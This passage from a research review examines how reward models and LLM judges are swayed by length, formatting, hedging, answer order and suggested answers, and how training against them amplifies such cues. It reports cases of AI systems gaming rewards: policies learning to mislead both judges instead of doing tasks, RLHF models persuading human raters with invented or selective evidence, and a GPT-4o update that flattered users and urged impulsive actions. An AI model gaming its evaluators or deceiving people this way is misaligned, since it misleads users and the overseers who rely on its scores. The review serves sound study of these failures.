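DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on the long solutions came from rewarding length. The newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data. A few of the rewrites may also have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score, though that seems unlikely to explain a 25-point drop.

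The penalty for length may be specific to maths. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers. But on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher scores (rank correlation 0.27, versus 0.61 for DeBERTa). Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. But the two results differ, so developers can't establish whether a reward model has a length bias by testing it on one kind of question.

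### Hedges, suggestions and the order of options

All five reward models penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated plainly. The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the models and four sets of questions. DeBERTa lost the least, but its accuracy was already low. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one in 73.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time, although a user would be better off with the hedge.

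A penalty for hedging would do less harm if it were smaller on questions that the reward model got wrong. On the maths questions, it rarely was. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version on 100% of the questions it had judged correctly and 99.7% of those it had judged incorrectly. But the penalty can depend on whether the model judged the question correctly. On a set of general questions with plausible wrong answers, the AllenAI model preferred the plain version on 84.6% of the questions it had judged correctly and only 23.5% of the others.

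To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to questions that the reward model had already answered correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. Even when the suggestion was correct, DeBERTa kept the right answer only 60.2% of the time, and Skywork-Llama-8B 89.3%. Some of the switches to wrong suggestions may therefore be instability caused by the extra text, and DeBERTa's 63.3% switch rate may have little to do with agreeing with the user.

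The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect a reward model's scores. This differs from the bias of a judge who favours the first of two answers, which a reward model can't show because it scores one answer at a time. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D, every model's accuracy changed. On maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and between 8 and 17 points for the newer models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the newer models varied by no more than about 5 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last.

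Reward models may also respond to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model roughly resembles that model's own writing. The correlations between these measures and reward were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some of the language models' styles. Unlike the tests of length and hedging, this one didn't hold quality constant, so answers in one model's style may earn higher rewards because that model writes better answers.

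### Memorised exceptions and flattering benchmarks

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, offer stronger evidence that reward models pick up the writer's identity. They trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They then compared the probability the model gave the rater's choice when it had trained on the pair and when it hadn't. A large difference means the model memorised the pair, because it couldn't predict the choice from the other pairs.

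In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, the best predictor of whether the reward model had memorised a pair of answers was which chatbots had written them. The reward model did much worse on unseen pairs in which an answer from a generally popular chatbot had lost. It seems to have learned to recognise the popular chatbots' writing and then memorised the cases in which they lost.

All the answers in the second dataset, Community Alignment, came from one model, so the reward model could not learn differences between chatbots. It did much worse on unseen pairs from raters with at most a secondary education, and memorised more of their training pairs. These raters' English and choice of topics were no different from other raters', but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues regard the gap as a quirk of how the dataset was collected,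 but their evidence can't rule out that these raters had different preferences.

The model treated length similarly. It learned that longer answers usually win and memorised pairs in which a brief answer, sometimes a single word, had won. It also learned that answers that do what the user asks usually win, and memorised the refusals that raters had preferred. When tested on pairs from its training data, such a model can appear to recognise when a short answer is better, but on a new prompt it applies the general rule.

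The reward model also memorised easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a poor use of the model's capacity, since a general rule should cover the easy cases. In PRISM, the result may be partly due to the training formula, which included the strength of each preference. The study's estimates of memorisation are also rough, because they rely on five runs without each pair, and the links it found between features and memorisation are correlations. A smaller set of tests on a larger model led to the same conclusions.

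A benchmark can fail to reveal such shortcuts if the same cues predict its correct answers. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such cues in RewardBench 2. In the safety section, the odds that an answer was the correct choice were up to 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this cue isn't wholly spurious, but a reward model could score well on that section by recognising apologies. In the factual accuracy section, the most predictive feature was the presence of headings. The search didn't test whether any reward model uses these cues.

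RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests for such shortcuts by presenting each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on Skywork v0.2, the dataset used to train the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The model chose the correct answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style and 87.6% when the correct one had the richer style. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

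## Are language models used as judges swayed by the same cues?

Many of the same cues sway LLM judges, even though these judges have some advantages over reward models. They read both answers together, they can reason before deciding, and developers can tell them to ignore length. Studies disagree about how much the cues sway them. Zhou and colleagues overturned 30.5% of one strong judge's correct verdicts by changing the lengths of the answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that some judges favour longer answers and others don't. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges. Most of this disagreement comes from how the studies measured the effect of length.

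### Giving the worse answer an advantage

Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers where human annotators had preferred one. To test a cue such as length, they had a language model rewrite both answers, adding the cue to the rejected answer and removing it from the preferred one. For some other cues, they left the answers unchanged and altered only their order or the accompanying text. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

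| Judge | All twelve cues | Length | Citations | Formatting | Confident tone | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4% | 51.2% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Prometheus did worst overall, although its developers trained it specifically to judge. Its small size doesn't fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, lost only 26.9% of its correct verdicts. But Selene-1-Mini, another small model trained to judge, lost 23.9%, so such training doesn't necessarily make a judge easier to sway.

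These figures overstate the harm to strong judges, which also changed many wrong verdicts to right ones. Across all twelve cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The same calculation gives a loss of 4.5 percentage points for o4-mini and 21.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A cue that always favours the worse answer shouldn't turn a wrong verdict into a right one, so something else must have changed too. Some pairs may be so close that any rewording changes the verdict. Gemini's check on the rewrites may also have made the task easier by removing pairs in which the better answer was hard to recognise. Zhou and colleagues combine the twelve cues in these counts, so it is unclear how much of o4-mini's 30.5% on length would remain after the same correction.

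Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for chance by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that repetition alone produces. They also point out that a judge that prefers long answers makes mistakes when the worse answer is longer, while one that prefers short answers makes them when the better answer is longer. The length test described above always lengthens the worse answer, so a judge biased towards short answers would pass it.

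### When the right verdict is a tie

Soumik used pairs of texts with the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one version was plain prose and the other used markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Five language models judged each pair in both orders between April and June 2025. Soumik scored each model by the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The scores ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68.

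To find out whether people share this preference, Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is so small that chance alone could move the human figure by about 12 points in either direction, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than expected by chance. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger comparison, people chose the structured version about 90% of the time. The two studies used different pairs, but because their estimates of the human preference vary so much, it is hard to say how much more the model judges favor formatting than people do.

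The judges' preference for markdown also depended on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematical and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference fell from +1.00 in mathematics to +0.25 in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and lists help more in a technical answer than in a story. Each topic had only ten questions, but a judge that simply favored formatting would probably not vary this much between topics.

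To test the effect of length, Soumik paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that added elaboration but no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version most strongly (+0.44), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the shorter version won only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be due to chance.

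In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could all detect missing content. Llama and the two Gemini models apparently also favoured longer answers when the extra length added little.

### What can a correlation on one benchmark show?

Norman and colleagues took 2,391 pairs of unaltered answers from MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length within each pair with each judge's verdicts. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The researchers conclude that length has become much less of a practical concern, but warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring it.

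The 21 judges included all five of Soumik's.

| Judge | Lean towards the longer version of the same content (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

A raw correlation combines two things: how the judge responds to length, and how length relates to quality in that benchmark. Suppose that the longer answer is better in only a third of the pairs. A judge picks the longer answer 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. The share of all pairs that the longer answer wins is

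1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.30 = 50%

The judge is biased toward longer answers, even though length seems to have no effect. It wrongly picks the longer answer in 30% of the cases where the shorter one is better, but wrongly picks the shorter answer in only 10% of the cases where the longer one is better. Conversely, even an unbiased judge's verdicts would correlate with length on Lin's examination answers, because longer answers to the same question tended to score higher.

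The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, but all 21 values are well below that. This may be luck, since the judges saw the same pairs and chance would affect their results in the same way. It may also come from the calculation. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and if the length difference stayed in the original order while the verdicts were recorded by position, a consistent judge's two verdicts would cancel out.

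Two of the 21 judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, were also used in a study of another task, with a very different result. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners averaged only 13 to 14 words more than losers. The correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25, which on its own would understate how often the longer summary won.

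When Zarei and colleagues made the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as the article, the longer one won only 57% of the time. The judges may have preferred longer summaries because they covered more of the article, rather than for their length. Forcing the summaries to the same length doesn't separate these explanations, because it also limits how much more one summary can cover than another.

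Comparing judges with people on the same pairs partly addresses this problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about two points less than people did. When the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. These were ordinary answers rather than specially written pairs, so the result supports Soumik's finding that at least some judges, including Llama, give length too much weight.

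### Which answer comes first?

Position bias is easier to establish than a preference for length or formatting, because researchers can test for it without knowing which answer is better. Swapping two answers can't change which one is better, so a judge that picks the first answer in both orders must be wrong at least once.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias in language-model judges by how far the share of wins for one position departed from 50%. On MT-Bench, the departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was highly consistent when it saw the same pair again in the same order (a reliability of 0.992), so repeating a comparison without swapping the order doesn't reveal position bias.

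They also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict and repeated the test on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench | Agreement with the correct label, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
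| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |

The most accurate judges on JudgeBench were also the least swayed by the order of the answers. This fits the idea that a judge relies on cues when it can't identify the better answer. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

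Soumik found almost no position bias (at most 0.04) but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie if ties are allowed. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this test but had a position bias of 0.125 on MT-Bench. Real pairs are harder because the answers differ and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters.

Position matters most when the answers are close and the judge has to choose one. Zarei and colleagues made their judges pick a winner between summaries of equal length. GPT-OSS-120B picked the same position in both orders for 24% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for as many as 53%. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts.

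Judges favour the first answer in some tests and the second in others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed 329 of its verdicts, and in 273 of those cases it picked whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 cases, although its position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041.

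Zarei and colleagues suggest that position bias in comparisons of two summaries arises because judges tend to favour the summary next to the article. All four judges leaned towards the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and three of the four leaned towards the first when the article came before them. This explanation may not extend to chat answers, which often have no source text, but the results show that a judge's position bias can depend on how developers lay out the prompt.

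### What happens inside a judge?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the cause of such biases in the judges' internal calculations. They first had seven language models score single answers from 1 to 10, with and without irrelevant cues. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points.

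Even that small rise excludes two kinds of favourable cue that had the opposite effect. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by nearly half a point on average. A note that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by almost 0.8 points, while a plausible academic citation made almost no difference. Judges that score one answer at a time may therefore lower scores for unfavourable cues more readily than they raise them for favourable ones.

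A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues compared these lists for the same answer with and without a cue, and used the differences to estimate a direction for each cue. They then changed the numbers while the judge was scoring. Moving them along a cue's direction lowered the score of an answer without the cue, and moving them in the opposite direction brought the score of a cued answer close to its original level. A random change of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

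The cue therefore acts through an identifiable part of the judge's calculations. Different cues seem to act partly through different routes. Substituting another cue's direction cut the effect by more than half, though it still did more than a random change. Xu and colleagues ran these interventions on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They showed that changing these numbers is enough to shift a score, but not that a cue normally works only this way. The experiments also don't show how the models acquired the biases in training.

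A judge's internal states can also give early warning of an unreliable verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used simple statistical models to predict, from the internal states of four judges, whether swapping two answers would change the verdict, even though the judge had seen only one order.

A judge's written reasons are a less dependable guide to what swayed its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same pairs of summaries labelled with the true source, the wrong source or an uninformative badge. The labels could influence both the verdict and the explanation, so a judge may praise a summary's accuracy when the label changed its verdict.

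### Newer judges and cheaper ones

Some biases have clearly shrunk. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer judges hardly ever changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. However, every pair had a known better answer, so the tests don't show what the newest judges do when they must choose between answers of nearly equal quality.

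Developers could lose this progress by switching to cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models. These return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text, and they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and each showed bias in three to eight of twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most of these models were built from ordinary language models, so starting with a capable model doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist cues.

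Citations and confident wording now have little effect on the strongest LLM judges, but still sway some small or specialised ones. The effect of length is less predictable. It was much smaller for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the controlled pairs show that capable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro could still favour padding in 2025. The near-zero correlations on MT-Bench are not strong enough evidence that this preference has since disappeared.

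Formatting has been the most persistent of these cues among strong judges. It overturned more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts than any other cue, and four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted answers when the content was the same. This preference is also the most debatable to call a bias, because many readers like structure too. But in Zhou and colleagues' test the formatted answer was worse, so a judge that chose it was wrong even if readers would have found it easier to scan.

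## What happens when a model is trained to please a swayed judge?

A judge's slight preference for bold type distorts only a few verdicts in an ordinary evaluation. It can have a larger effect in training, because the model's answers keep shifting toward whatever the judge rewards.

### Why selection favours overrated answers

A reward model's score reflects both quality and error, so the highest-scoring answer tends to be one with a large error in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

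An invented example shows how the error can undo the benefit of selection. Half of a model's drafts are correct. Another 1% of the drafts are wrong but have a style that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model scores correct drafts above all the other wrong ones. Between a random correct draft and a random wrong one, it picks the correct draft 98% of the time, which would be an excellent benchmark result.

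| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the chosen draft is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

A set of four drafts usually includes a correct one and seldom includes an overrated one. A set of 256 includes at least one overrated draft 92% of the time, and the reward model then picks an overrated one.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the outcome depends on the reward model's largest errors. If the errors follow the same bell curve for good and bad answers, generating more drafts keeps improving the quality of the chosen one. If very large errors are more common than in a bell curve, quality can eventually fall back to that of a random draft, or even lower if the largest errors favour bad answers, as in the table.

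Such declines seem to be rare in practice. Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on sets of 32 answers to questions in maths, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, and found declines only in programming. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a fault that affects one answer in a thousand. The tests also measured only correctness, and a cue can become more common without making answers less correct.

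Suppose a confident opening appears in 30% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A reward model picks the best of 16 drafts, always ranking correct drafts above wrong ones and using confidence only to break ties. On questions where half the drafts are correct, it picks a correct answer with a confident opening 93% of the time. On questions where every draft is wrong, the answer it picks has a confident opening 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1, so a user can learn almost nothing from a confident opening about whether the answer is correct.

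### The same effect in RLHF

RLHF puts similar pressure on the model itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the standard formula for the ideal result of training, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

If a cue adds w to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the odds that an output contains the cue by e^(βw), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model means a larger β.

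Suppose raters favoured a cue in 60% of comparisons, which gives it a bonus of 0.41, and 20% of the model's answers initially contain it. The share rises to 27% with a β of 1, 65% with a β of 5 and 94% with a β of 10, although the raters' preference is equally mild in each case. Real training only approximates this formula.

The researchers also measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each quiz question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N selection to ordinary replies, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew and less common on the others.

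One reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. This may help explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model never agrees with a particular false claim, the reward model has no sycophantic answers to reward.

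### Rising scores and falling quality

Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* summarises the classic experiment on this problem, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, and then trained language models to maximise the proxies' scores. The proxies' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall came later and was gentler.

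In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with LLM judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a capable open model, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Models trained against judges that gave a score immediately came to earn nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

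Using judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem at first, because the scores gpt-oss-120b gave also rose. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead both judges instead of doing the tasks. Adding warnings to gpt-oss-120b's instructions didn't fix this. One of the trained models, built on the small Llama 3.1 8B, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. The judge there was GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training.

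The judges' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of the results of training against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet training against the larger judge led to much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b than training against the smaller one.

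### Do wrong answers become more convincing to people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters on the outputs of two models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

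For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

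Thirty-five freelancers judged the arguments. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each argument and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, paid raters more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which model had written an answer.

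| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters did worse than chance on answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so raters saw new wrong answers to the same questions.

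Laziness doesn't explain the change, because raters used the full three minutes on the arguments both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model presented invented or selective evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less, and its programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead in a smaller follow-up, correctness rose and the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

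The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, asked only for right-or-wrong verdicts and didn't vary the raters' ability. Three minutes is also very little time to check an argument against a long passage.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a more serious problem with the code, which cut the passages to 482 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The main way left for the model being trained to get a higher reward was to argue more plausibly.

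Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1) that reasoned before answering, and complete passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the restricted passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. But they repeated only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human ratings, so people might still find the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

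The programming result is less vulnerable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defends the design, saying that shortened inputs are common in training software and that real raters with limited time can't check long documents either.

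That defence is reasonable for some judges, but the original paper didn't mention these restrictions. The question-answering results are best treated as evidence about training where neither the model nor the reward model can tell which answer is right. Even then, a bad outcome isn't certain. Gui and colleagues hid the questions from four reward models on two sets of maths problems, and selection clearly went wrong in only one of the eight cases.

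*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval rose and honesty fell after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. On a test about a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These results don't show whether readers believed the statements, which Wen and colleagues had tried to measure.

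### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

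OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

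A moderate change in how rewards are weighted can make training encourage a behavior it previously discouraged. Suppose, as a made-up example, that flattery lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises the user-feedback reward by 1.5 points. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.25 points if the main reward has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, but raises it by 0.25 points if the two are weighted equally.

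OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that the clicks favoured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such doubts even when user tests look good.

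Pleasing users can also make a model less accurate. The 2026 review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness. In another study the review covers, people preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them.

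Public voting can reward style in a similar way. In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Lambert explains that the entry was an experimental version tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

### How a reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Sycophancy was a known risk, but nobody had thought to test for this habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

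The habit was strongest in "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that used the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't, for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher.

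OpenAI didn't publish the size of this preference. It may have been reasonable at first, because mentioning a goblin is fair evidence of a playful style when few answers do it. It becomes much weaker evidence as the model mentions goblins more often.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can carry over to another.

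Reused training data can keep a habit going after its original reward has gone. Developers often train a new model partly on answers that an earlier model wrote. If a reward has made goblins common in those answers, the new model learns to mention goblins before it receives any reward for them. Another round of training with the same reward raises the rate further. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives little protection, because that model already mentions goblins more often.

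Small changes compound quickly in such a loop. Suppose a word appears in 1% of answers and each round of training raises its odds by half. After one round it appears in 1.5% of answers, which few people would notice, but after ten rounds it appears in 37%.

OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. One would expect this from the loop, although OpenAI didn't report training a version without those examples for comparison. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins.

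Rewards may also favour much more ordinary phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that human raters and open reward models tend to prefer text containing "rather than". The effect in each comparison is modest, and much of it comes from the added length, since another clause of the same length earns most of the gain. But if training amplified the preference, users would probably take much longer to notice the phrase than they took to notice the goblins.

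## Can the influence of a cue be removed?

OpenAI could drop the reward that favoured goblins, but developers can't drop a reward for helpfulness just because it also favours long or confident answers. Instead, they try to remove the cue's influence and keep the rest of the reward. They can correct the final scores, change the preference data and retrain, or alter the reward model's internal calculations. Most of these methods weaken the cue they target, but they can also push a model into the opposite bias or make another cue more common in its answers.

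### Adjusting the scores

The simplest repair leaves the judge alone and corrects the results. In 2024 Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with a baseline's. In the same year Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control for the rankings on Chatbot Arena, covering length, headings, bold type and lists. Both methods add style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form,

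log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + w × (style_A − style_B)

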